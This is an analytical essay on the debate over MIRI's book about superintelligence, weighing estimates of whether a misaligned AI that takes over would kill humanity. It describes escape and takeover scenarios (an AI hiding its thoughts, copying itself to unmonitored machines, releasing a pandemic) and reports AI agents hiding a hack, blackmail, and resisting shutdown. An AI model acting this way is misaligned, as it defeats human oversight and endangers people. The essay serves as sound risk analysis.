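In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, one of the answers to readers' questions on the book's website, MIRI's communications team writes that "It's overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone" and that the book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They ask readers to imagine someone who sees a friend lift a vial of poison and shouts, "Don't drink that! You'll die!" The friend might conceivably reach a hospital where a brilliant doctor invents a cure that saves their life but leaves them paralysed from the neck down, but nobody would expect the person shouting to mention this.

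On this reading, the title is a warning to people who can still put the vial down. The comparison relies on survival being both very rare and a poor outcome, so that the omitted exception gives the friend no reason to drink. Both conditions fit what people at MIRI believe, but someone who thought the poison killed one drinker in four would not think survival was rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less sure how events would unfold. Their book includes a story in which an AI escapes from its laboratory, runs copies of itself on unmonitored machines and eventually releases a virus. MIRI's *One Extinction Scenario* says that this is not a prediction, because every detail makes a particular story less likely. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of happening as told. The ending can still be very likely if most other stories end the same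 way. Soares compares his confidence to playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. He is sure he would lose, but less sure which piece would give checkmate. Like Michael Tontchev's chess comparison, this supports only the prediction that humans would lose. The prediction that everyone would die also needs the argument from indifference.

*The statement "IABIED" is true* (Kendiukhov, 2025), a blog post whose title uses the book's initials, complains that critics treat three claims as one: that the book's arguments are sound, that its title is true, and that governments should stop AI development. Kendiukhov thinks the title would be true even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because humanity has to solve many hard, independent problems at the same time and in a hurry.

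To use invented numbers, if there are ten such problems and people have a 70% chance of solving each, they have about a 3% chance of solving them all. If half of the problems turn out to be imaginary, the chance of success rises only to 17%, so the pessimists could be wrong about half of their list and still be right to expect failure. The 95% figure is harder to defend, because if 19 problems out of 20 turned out to be imaginary, people would need to solve only one and would have a 70% chance of success.

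Having more arguments than necessary also supports only part of the case. Failure on any one of the problems might produce a misaligned superintelligence, but everyone dies only if that AI has no sufficient reason to spare people. Soares's routes to extinction all depend on that premise, so if it is false, the book's title could be false even if every other argument in the book is sound. Kendiukhov is more convincing when he says that the case for a halt does not require near certainty.

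### Why MIRI puts it so bluntly

MIRI is trying to bring about a worldwide halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In its 2024 mission update, it said it wanted the major governments to agree to stop until people understood the technology far better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. Such an agreement would need enforcement, and Soares has said he could imagine supporting air strikes on data centres in Canada if those centres had a real chance of producing superintelligence.

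In 2024, MIRI's communications manager explained why the institute would not follow advice to be more diplomatic. Advisers had suggested that an organisation with its goal should save up credibility and keep to opinions that politicians already treat as respectable. The manager said that many other groups were already taking this approach, and that people who worked for them often agreed with MIRI in private but gave the public a "watered-down version". That left "a void at the candid end of the communication spectrum" for MIRI to fill. The manager also believed that audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and knew when someone was manipulating them.

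The manager thought the effect on legislation probably mattered most. Legislators compromise, the manager argued, so a moderate request tends to become a weak law. They would pass and enforce a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children". The manager accepted that MIRI might lose some invitations in the short term by being blunt, but hoped that a reputation for straight talk would last longer. Yudkowsky made the case more simply when asked about the book in September 2025 for *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025). He said that some people might be put off, but "Someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening".

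MIRI's strategy serves both candour and persuasion, which are separate goals. In its 2024 mission update, MIRI called honesty "a good default" and described its communications as "instrumental support for our policy objective". For people who put the probability of extinction above 90%, the frank message and the rousing one are nearly the same, so they give up little by choosing either. MIRI also planned from the start to divide the material between a short, powerful book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the nuance that the book would have to leave out. The answer about "complete certitude" is in the online reference, so people who have only seen the book's cover will not have read it.

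At the end of 2025, it was still a matter of judgement whether bluntness works better than diplomacy. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, and that its meetings with policymakers had become more productive. But politicians who dislike a book seldom say so to the people promoting it, and MIRI was still hoping to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of message were effective.

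MIRI has not softened its position since. On its home page in 2026, it calls human extinction the "default consequence" of creating superintelligence and says that survival depends on delay. The word "default" allows that people could prevent the outcome, as does the "if" in the title. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary in September by giving away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". A month later Soares told the podcast host that he was an "AI kills all humans guy" rather than an "AI job apocalypse guy".

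In November MIRI took the message to people who may never read the book. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, described MIRI's new advertising campaign about extinction risk, with a film for cinemas and outdoor advertisements planned for New York. MIRI's chief executive said the campaign was meant to let people "see what they're being signed up for". rcc welcomed the effort but thought the film would persuade few newcomers, because it presents superintelligence as a threat to everything people love without explaining how it would become one. rcc added that the film never defines "superintelligence", which viewers might confuse with the US government's new name for all AI.

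## The case that humans might survive an AI takeover

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that misaligned AI could seize power, and that an AI with total power and no reason to spare people would end up killing everyone. But they disagree with MIRI about whether the AI would have such a reason.

Some of the press treated Christiano's 2026 warning about irreversible loss of control as a warning of extinction. In comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said a takeover was "reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths", but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. Because that figure includes disasters with survivors, his probability of extinction given takeover can't be higher than about 50% and is probably lower. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guesses a 25% chance of extinction given takeover. He calls the view that everyone would almost certainly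 die "implausible", and says he has not found the replies to the counterarguments very compelling.

### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano's main complaint was that Soares had not estimated how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually have.

The figure is so small because an AI that spreads through space would find nearly all its resources far from Earth. Sparing people would mostly just delay it. To avoid killing them with the heat and pollution from its factories, it would have to slow down for a while or pause long enough to move people somewhere safe. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks it would probably be less than a month.

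A delay matters to such an AI because the expanding universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. But this happens over billions of years, and a month is about one 12-billionth of a billion years. This gives a rough sense of why Greenblatt puts the loss at "probably well less than one billionth" of what AIs could eventually obtain.

Christiano thought the other gains were smaller still. He called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error compared with the loss from the delay. Soares had also argued that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival. Another commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that running them would not take many resources compared with keeping the person alive.

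An AI that gave human lives no weight would still kill everyone to gain an extra trillionth of the available resources, so the argument from indifference holds. But even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could outweigh such a small gain. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. On the same scale, a billionth would be $100,000 a year.

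Yudkowsky responded to this argument in a 2024 essay, saying that a superintelligence would not leave Earth even a little sunlight. About one part in two billion of the sun's light falls on Earth, so an AI that surrounded the sun with collectors could leave a gap for us and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford it, but being rich does not make him give $77 to everyone who asks.

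This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would spare us just because doing so would take few of its resources. Christiano and Greenblatt do not think so, since their argument also requires the AI to have some motive for sparing us. The comparison also leaves out the difference between refusing a gift and taking something by force. Arnault may ignore a stranger's letter, but he presumably would not kill the stranger for $77. An AI that blocked the sun would be taking light that people already depend on.

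A harder problem, raised by a reader of Greenblatt's post, is that a slight preference for keeping humans around might save nobody, because an AI might not divide its resources in proportion to its preferences. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI might like having humans around and still prefer the galaxy, just as someone who likes tea but prefers coffee may order coffee every time.

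Greenblatt replied that he meant care strong enough that the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however much that came to in absolute terms. He thinks people often care in this way, and doubts that even someone who mostly wants to maximise total welfare would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The reader accepted that humans behave like this but thought it a poor guide to AI systems trained to maximise a reward. Greenblatt's assumption of slight care is therefore stronger than it sounds, because the AI has to mind killing people even after it learns how much it could gain.

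### Care picked up in training

In another exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that an AI could plausibly come to care this much without anyone managing to align it. He pointed to humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed. Humans kill cows for food, but they would not usually kill them for a negligible gain, and Christiano estimated that they would collectively give far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures. He thought it would be odd to feel sure that AI systems would be a million times less kind than humans.

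He also expected an AI's preferences to be messy. A mind with many separate wants is more likely to have at least one that involves the welfare of weaker beings. Training would be unlikely to remove such a small want, because acting on it would use almost none of the system's resources.

MIRI's researchers believe that nobody knows how to give an AI the aims they choose. Christiano answered that evolution was not trying to make humans kind either, yet many are. He also considered the objection that humans pick out their own quirks and imagine that other minds will share them. That objection would be fair against someone who expected AI systems to enjoy art because humans do. But any species, kind or not, that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, so the question does not come from human quirks.

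Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would be kind because he thought human kindness depended on many accidents. Our ancestors lived in small groups, traded favours, could not track exactly who owed what, and used empathy to predict one another. An AI would share few of these conditions. Christiano thought this list weakened Yudkowsky's conclusion. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and an AI might have its own. For example, companies train AI systems to imitate human writing and reward them for treating people well.

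Christiano did find one objection strong. Evolution shaped people's motives while they were not very clever, and had little time to adjust them afterwards. Companies continue to train an AI as it becomes more capable, so they might eventually train kindness out of it. Christiano thought this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training. He could see such arguments lowering the chance that an AI would care slightly about people to about 50%, or somewhat below, but not to nearly zero.

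Human behaviour shows that an intelligent mind can care about weaker ones, but it is much poorer evidence of how often that happens, or of whether humans would be among the creatures an AI cared about. One example cannot support a precise probability, and the human record is mixed. Humans protect some animals in reserves and raise others in factory farms, and they have often shown no kindness to people outside their own group.

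Twenty years ago, researchers often imagined a superintelligence whose aims had no connection to human ones. Today, companies train their main models on a vast amount of human writing and then reward them for being helpful and harmless. Some people who worry about AI think this training makes an AI considerably more likely to care slightly about people, even if its developers failed to align it. On this view, misalignment would distort human values, but some concern for people might remain.

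Sceptics reply that a model can produce kind words without wanting anyone to be well. Human writing also contains cruelty, so imitating it could produce a cruel AI as well as a kind one. And an AI that can think about its own aims might keep only a few of them. The OpenAI agents that hid their hacking in 2026 do not show whether AIs would care about human survival. A system can deceive its developers about a hack and still weakly prefer that they stay alive, and current models have never been in a position where they could safely disregard people.

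### Care that still ruins people

Soares concedes more of this than the book's title suggests. In reply to Christiano, he called it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doubted that this would keep actual humans alive.

Soares argued that there are many ways to care about a weaker creature, and most are not what the creature would want. An AI might grant people's wishes, and most people might ruin themselves with wishes they had not thought through. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences and have to decide whether the baby should ever grow up. It might prefer an improved copy of humanity to the original. Soares suggested that humans who care about the natural world might similarly preserve the environment but redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. If an AI improved people that thoroughly, he would say that it had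 killed them and built something else.

Christiano thought this made ordinary kindness sound far more difficult than it is. Suppose humans met a weaker alien species that could talk to them, and wanted to help it. If the aliens said they would regard the proposed help as murder, most people would try something else. They could ask the aliens what they wanted, or leave them alone, without a complete theory of what was good for them. Christiano conceded that a few people with unusual moral views might insist on going ahead anyway, but he did not expect most kind minds to work that way.

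Soares said the exchange had made him slightly more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them into something it preferred, rather than kill them. He also wasn't sure that his confidence in their deaths would go above 90%. By Greenblatt's definition, an AI that rewires people's minds without their consent has killed them if they become extremely different people. The two men could therefore agree on what an AI would do to someone's brain and that the person had died. Their main disagreement is about whether a slightly caring AI would let people refuse the changes.

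Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worried instead that an AI might begin with something like human kindness and lose it as it grew more intelligent, without ever deciding to be unkind. He compared this to ancient people wondering how their descendants would treat the gods of the sky and the harvest. The descendants stopped making offerings because they no longer believed in such gods. Similarly, a superintelligence might conclude that "existing people" was not a sensible category to care about, and that kindness was better directed at all the minds it could create. The eight billion people already alive would then have no special place.

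Pushing a value to its limit can change it. Someone who wants to make people smile might tell jokes, but a machine that maximised smiles might paralyse people's faces into smiles. Habryka expected "being kind to humans" to go wrong in a similar way if an intelligence far greater than ours pursued it.

Christiano argued that if long reflection reliably removed concern for existing creatures, it should do so in humans too. He did not believe that humans who thought for long enough would choose to wipe out weaker beings to make room for better ones. Greenblatt agreed, at least where the weaker beings wanted to live. Habryka was less sure, and thought that he himself might well come to give no special weight to creatures that already existed. None of them could point to a mind that had been through such a process, so their disagreement rests on how they imagine their own values changing over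 thousands or millions of years of thought.

Competition could gradually eliminate AIs' slight care for people even if no individual AI stopped caring. If many AI systems are spreading as fast as they can, and those that stop to protect people fall behind, the least scrupulous will end up with most of the resources. Greenblatt doubts that this would eliminate care that takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, because a patient AI could secure its position first and be kind afterwards. In an all-out race, though, even a short pause to protect people might mean losing its whole share rather than a tiny fraction of it. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expected one AI to win too quickly for a long struggle over resources.

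### Payment from someone else

Under the trade argument, even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips (the traditional example of a pointless aim) might spare humans in exchange for more paperclips or the means to make them.

People could not bargain for their survival after an AI takeover, since the AI could take whatever they offered. Making a deal beforehand would be nearly as hard. Soares imagined people who keep an AI locked up and agree to release it if it promises them half the universe. An AI that intended to break the promise would say the same things as one that intended to keep it. Unless people could tell the two apart, the AI would gain nothing from honesty. Soares argued that people who could read an AI's intentions that well could probably build one that wanted to help them, so they would not need to bargain.

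Greenblatt accepts that such reasoning rules out humans getting a large share of the universe. He suggests instead that others might compensate the AI for the tiny amount of resources it would need to spare people. For example, the AI might meet an alien civilisation as it spreads through space. If some aliens would reward it for having kept humans alive, it would make sense to keep a few.

Soares called it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens, who might put the revived people in a zoo. He thought most people would still call the earlier part of this story death. Storing a scan might also take fewer resources than feeding someone for a billion years, so an AI interested only in payment could have little reason to keep bodies alive. Greenblatt replies that the main drawback for the AI in either case is the delay at the start, since scanning everyone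 would also take time and moving people into shelters might not take much longer.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that the aliens would want to buy, because they would need to be kind in a very particular way, saddened by the loss of humanity even if they could create a trillion happy beings elsewhere. The commenter gave trade with aliens only a 5% to 10% chance of saving us.

The other possible trading partners are humans, or beings much like them, who succeeded in aligning their AI where we failed. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes a way for them to make the trade. Suppose a civilisation builds a superintelligence that shares its aims, and settles a large part of the universe. It then runs many realistic simulations of worlds like ours, around the time they build powerful AI. In some, a misaligned AI takes over. If that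 AI leaves people alone and permanently commits itself to doing so, its simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, they stop it and give it no planets.

A misaligned AI that seizes power in the real world could not be sure that it was real. Sparing people would cost it one planet if it was, and would earn it ten if it was not. If *p* is the probability it assigns to being in such a simulation, it does better by sparing people when

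10*p* > 1 − *p*

This holds whenever *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9%, so the AI would only need to think there was a moderate chance that it was in a simulation.

The calculation assumes that the AI values each planet equally and gives up only Earth. Ten planets might be far too few if a month's delay could lose it as much as a galaxy. The successful civilisation could offer several galaxies, which would still be a tiny share of what it owned, but its members would have to want to give that much. The AI must also commit itself before it becomes clever enough to recognise a simulation, and Greenblatt has acknowledged that an AI might not consider such deals until it was too late.

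Matolcsi answers three objections that Soares had made to similar ideas. One is that humanity's chances might be far worse than they look. Someone who gives a 20% chance of success may only be expressing ignorance, and failure may be almost inevitable. Soares explained this using a version of quantum physics in which history constantly splits into branches. If success from here would take 75 lucky coin flips, failures outnumber successes by about 40 billion trillion to one, and the survivors could not buy even one star for each branch that failed. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly that bad. He adds that the survivors need not share our history up to today, and might come from a branch that diverged 200 years ago and went better.

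Soares also pointed out that misaligned AI systems could want many different things, so the survivors might not know what to offer. In a simulation, they could watch what the AI did instead of guessing. Giving it planets would also avoid the problem, because an AI could use them for paperclips, gold statues or anything else.

The remaining objection is that the survivors might prefer to spend everything on their own future. Soares suspects that one large happy civilisation is worth more than two small ones, so the purchase would be a bad deal. Matolcsi replies that plenty of people would gladly give up a few planets to save a world like ours, and promises to do so himself if he gets the chance. A small group of donors would be enough if the rest of their civilisation let them spend their share as they liked.

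This makes the proposal harder to dismiss than a vague hope that clever AI systems will cooperate. But it depends on donors who may never exist and on how an unfamiliar mind would reason about them, and nobody can test either. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares said he was not arguing "with high confidence" against a small future for humanity on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He considered such outcomes a side issue compared with the loss of everything else the universe might have contained.

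### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt tried to combine these considerations in his September 2025 post, which he called "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. All his figures are conditional on a takeover.

He starts with industrial expansion, and gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because it hopes to get something in trade for sparing them. When a reader asked how much he relied on each motive, he tentatively said 60% on trade and 40% on the AI's own preferences.

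He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive to save people would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a serious loss. It might be racing other AI systems. Or it might never get round to saving people, just as large organisations often neglect easy tasks unrelated to their main work. These numbers give about a 70% chance that a motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68).

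Greenblatt then reduces the chance that the AI's motive is too weak from 20% to 15%, because he thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that it cares much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of its resources on people. He also allows for an AI that does not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

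Greenblatt adds 4% for extinction caused by an AI that actively wants to kill people or do something equally bad to them. Training on human data could also lead to this, since an AI that learns to care about people might learn to want something terrible for them. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive.

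The takeover itself adds another 5%. A relatively weak AI might release a plague or start a war because it could not otherwise be sure of winning, and failed attempts by other systems could kill many people first. Greenblatt was somewhat reassured that human coups usually kill a small part of a country's population. One reader objected that coup leaders want subjects to rule, whereas an AI would not need any. Greenblatt replied that rulers who get their income from minerals do not need many subjects either, and that an AI might do better to gain power gradually than to provoke a desperate response.

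The three figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. He then guesses that if humanity survives, about 35% of people still die on average. The expected share of people who die is

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

or about half. With a little over eight billion people alive, that means roughly four billion expected deaths. This is an average over very different outcomes, including some where everyone dies and others where hardly anyone does.

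The result depends heavily on the 85%. The commenter who doubted that aliens would pay could not "honestly give a probability of more than 10-15%" that an AI would have even a slight reason to keep us. Of that, he attributed 1% to the AI learning to care about us in training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of history, and the rest to aliens.

Greenblatt believes that an AI with no motive to spare people would kill everyone as it expands. If he is right, his 15% for extinction from industrial expansion matches the 15% chance that the AI has no such motive. If the other causes of extinction act independently and have the probabilities he gives them, the chance of extinction is 1 − (*m* × 0.96 × 0.95), where *m* is the chance that the AI has a motive to spare people. The table also uses his guess that 35% of people die if humanity survives.

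| Chance that the AI has a motive to spare people | Chance of extinction given takeover | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 15% (the commenter's upper figure) | 86% | 91% |
| 10% (the commenter's lower figure) | 91% | 94% |

The top row is slightly below Greenblatt's 25% because he added his probabilities and rounded up, while the formula allows for overlap between the causes. The middle row is roughly what someone might estimate if they accept Christiano's argument about kindness but give the trade argument no weight. Greenblatt has said he gives the AI about a 50% chance of being slightly kind without any payment.

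A reader can move from Greenblatt's position nearly all the way to MIRI's by changing one number, which nobody has measured. It is a judgement about the motives of a kind of mind that does not exist yet and the possible generosity of beings that may not exist at all. Greenblatt has also changed his own estimates. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill the rest, which gives a 33% chance of extinction. Asked why the first figure was so high, he said his estimate that day was closer to a third. He later edited the comment to give about 20%. The 25% in his post is best read as a rough estimate meaning "quite possible, but less likely than not".

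### What survival might mean

In most of the futures in which Greenblatt expects humanity to survive, people would have lost control for good, and in many of those futures a large share of people would be dead.

How well the survivors lived could depend on how much of its resources the AI was willing to use on them. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of those resources. Keeping people in shelters while machines boiled the oceans would take less, and running scans of their brains on a computer might take only about a trillionth. An AI with barely enough motive to save anyone might therefore choose the scans. One with a slightly stronger motive might build the shelters, where people could live for generations without ever being able to go outside.

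Some people would rather die than live like that, and many would not think of a scan as themselves. Christiano also hoped for much more than survival. He wanted humanity to build "an excellent and flourishing civilization".

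## Critics who think the whole forecast is overstated

Christiano and Greenblatt take the danger of a takeover seriously and disagree with MIRI mainly about what would happen afterward. Many reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accept that companies may build a superintelligence but doubt that it would almost certainly seize power. Their main disagreement is over P(takeover | built), so they say little about how people would fare under a superintelligence's rule.

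MIRI's estimate of a more than 90% chance of extinction requires the chance of takeover, if the AI is built, to be above 90% too. A critic can therefore reject the estimate and still think takeover is likely. A 30% chance that ordinary training happens to produce a safe AI would be enough reason to reject it.

### Whether anyone can test the theory

The harshest review is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human jobs. They mention at the outset that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They attack the claim that present methods would give a superintelligence aims that conflict with ours, and they complain that no observation could count against that claim.

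These critics want Yudkowsky and Soares to make a prediction about weaker systems that people could check now, not to produce a hostile superintelligence. They found parables instead, and they call the method closer to theology than to science. The chapter on where an AI's aims come from has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company but, by the critics' account, almost no research on real models.

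Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues count this as evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing that a model repeatedly trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its aims are. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without some specific sign of malice.

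That comparison relies on long experience of co-workers, very few of whom are poisoners, and nobody has such a record for superintelligent AI. But the cookie example does show a weakness in the pessimists' reply. Suppose a safe AI would behave well 99% of the time and a scheming one 95% of the time. Seeing good behaviour would then multiply the odds that an AI is safe by only about 1.04 (0.99 ÷ 0.95). Good behaviour is therefore little reassurance, but it doesn't support the pessimists' view, so they need other grounds for their confidence.

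Bad behaviour could be more informative. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six examples, including blackmail by an Anthropic model and a period when Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". They see these as signs of alien drives, while Barnett and colleagues consider them rare examples of human vices.

One reader who discussed Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum didn't find human-like motives reassuring, since a selfish human with superhuman abilities could be a disaster too. This supports the fear of takeover but weakens the prediction that everyone would die, because an AI with human-like motives seems more likely to care slightly about people, which might lead it to spare them. Another reader objected to the demand for data because, if some dangers appear only in very capable systems, people have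 to reason about them in advance. Such reasoning can show that a danger deserves attention, but it can't justify 90% confidence unless its premises about training are at least that certain.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, doesn't expect current models to plan world conquest, because such plans earn no reward in training. He expects smaller signs, such as models gathering resources or avoiding shutdown in the middle of a task, and says that some have already done so. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which broadly fits his prediction. But Barnett and colleagues also expect AI systems to cheat to get a high score, so the incident does little to show which view is right.

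### How closely an AI's aims follow its training

Barnett and colleagues also reject the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain far less information than its brain and nothing it learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so they think it is more like learning than evolution. They conclude that "you do get what you train for", just as a child who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

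Harms answers that training rewards what a model does, whatever its reasons. He cites an example from the book's supplement of a company training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, since any of these preferences would get the barn painted. This argument doesn't depend on evolution. Harms grants that engineers can foresee new situations and prepare a model for them, which evolution could not do for contraception, but he doubts that they will foresee enough. He imagines a person who has become a computer program and rewritten their own mind to want only accounting work. Almost nothing in a model's training prepares it to deal with such a being.

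The child who learns to condemn moneylending is facing a familiar practice, whereas Harms worries about situations that nobody has met, and a superintelligence would create many of those. AI training is more direct than evolution, which is a reason to expect it to produce fewer surprises, but neither side can say how many fewer.

### Whether people would get more than one try

Barnett and colleagues also doubt that engineers would get only one try, because they see no sharp line between AI that people can correct and AI that can defeat them. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, yet it could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend time at a similar level of power, where people could observe and fix problems, as OpenAI did between its early models and GPT-5.

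In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier traces the authors' certainty to a belief in "fast takeoff", a rapid jump from AI that is worse than humans at most intellectual tasks to AI that is better. She is worried about superintelligence herself, but she argues that if AI improves gradually, even fairly quickly, people will have more than one chance to learn how to control it. She was surprised that the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences in its introduction and never defends it.

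She also faults the authors for failing to change their minds. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand, and concluded that its values would warp as it improved itself. The book says companies now "grow" AI, and gives this as a reason to expect strange values. Collier finds it suspicious that opposite premises lead to the same conclusion. A conclusion can still hold after its premises change if several independent arguments support it, but then the authors needed to explain what the newer evidence adds.

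Yudkowsky told Collier that his case does not depend on fast takeoff. Harms replied to her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, and Zvi took the same side in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, pointing out that the AI in the book's own story does not improve explosively. But Zvi treats one of Yudkowsky's failed predictions as a major source of hope. Yudkowsky expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has spent years in between. Systems in that range might help researchers make later systems safe.

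The philosopher Will MacAskill builds on this hope in a short review. He imagines people working with AI slightly below human ability to align a human-level system, which then helps to align the next one. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, compares a gradual rise in AI's abilities to a general whose government gives him one new soldier a day. However slowly his army grows, testing him while he is too weak to stage a coup is a poor guide to what he will do once he can. Bensinger also doubted that AI assistants would help much. Those too weak to be dangerous would probably get stuck or be confidently wrong, and cleverer ones might have reasons to mislead the people relying on them.

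The example of the general is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow progress is safe in itself. But a slow rise would also give impatient or careless generals time to reveal themselves, and give their government time to change how it chose and supervised them. Bensinger accepts that present research has some value but says MIRI considers it insufficient. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure of that, when the work could include help from human-level AI and methods for containing untrusted systems.

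MacAskill isn't certain of slow progress either. His best guess is that once AI does all AI research, it will pack three to five years of progress into one year, but he gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger jump. Bensinger adds that Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual progress, said in 2022 that he might raise his estimate of the chance of a sudden jump to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he did lose.

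### Whether a hostile AI would win

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. He mostly agrees with the critics above on alignment but goes further than they do on the other two questions.

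The book's fictional AI, Sable, hides its thoughts in a language its makers can't read, steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus sees a chance to stop it at every step. Developers could treat unreadable thoughts as a warning sign, and companies and laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap AI models could read everything a stronger one writes. By the time a superintelligence exists, billions of other capable AI agents might exist too, and some might oppose it.

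Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, complained in his review that Yudkowsky and Soares string together unlikely events. Zvi replied that the AI in the story tries many routes and keeps backups, so no single failure would stop it. For example, if an AI has five independent plans, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If people would shut it down after two failed attempts, that chance falls to 51%. The strength of Marcus's objection therefore depends on whether people would notice a failed attempt and respond in time.

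Kraus thinks people would be more alert than they are in the story. Its AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet Sable's makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. He considers this unrealistic and notes that AI companies already have to comply with laws such as the European Union's AI Act. But law and public concern did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and it is far from clear that they would stop a more capable system.

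### The 2.6% estimate

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog has combined such doubts into a numerical estimate. Harms quotes it in full and checked with the blogger what each step meant. The estimate lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, much as Cappelen and his colleagues listed four. The probability that each one works assumes that the earlier ones have failed.

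| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that everything so far has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch a dangerous AI, shut it down and ban the technology | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

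The two alignment steps lower the estimate the most. Together they reduce the risk from 90% to 8.1%, and without them the final figure would be 29%. The first and last steps have little effect. If superintelligence were certain to arrive and certain to be able to win, the total would rise only to 3.6%.

The blogger accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of overclaiming, but his own estimate fails to separate extinction from loss of control, as a careful warning would. He calls the result his credence in "extinction from misalignment", then describes it as the chance that AI will kill everyone "or leave the world no longer in humanity's hands". His last step also covers an AI that could kill people or otherwise disempower them. The 2.6% is therefore an estimate of takeover, including takeovers that everyone survives. If Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, the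 chance of extinction by this route is about 0.65%.

Harms mainly objects to the method, which Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy" about ten years ago. Someone who splits an event into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely. Splitting survival into steps can likewise make extinction look likely. Harms supposes that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, which gives a 63% chance that it kills everyone within the century.

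The blogger had anticipated this complaint and said that he was already assuming the earlier steps had failed. Harms doubts that he adjusted enough. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is harder than the blogger expected, so the better methods should look less promising too. Several of them are more training of the same kind. If that failure halved his confidence in the next two safeguards, to 35% and 30%, the total would be 9.8%, nearly four times his estimate.

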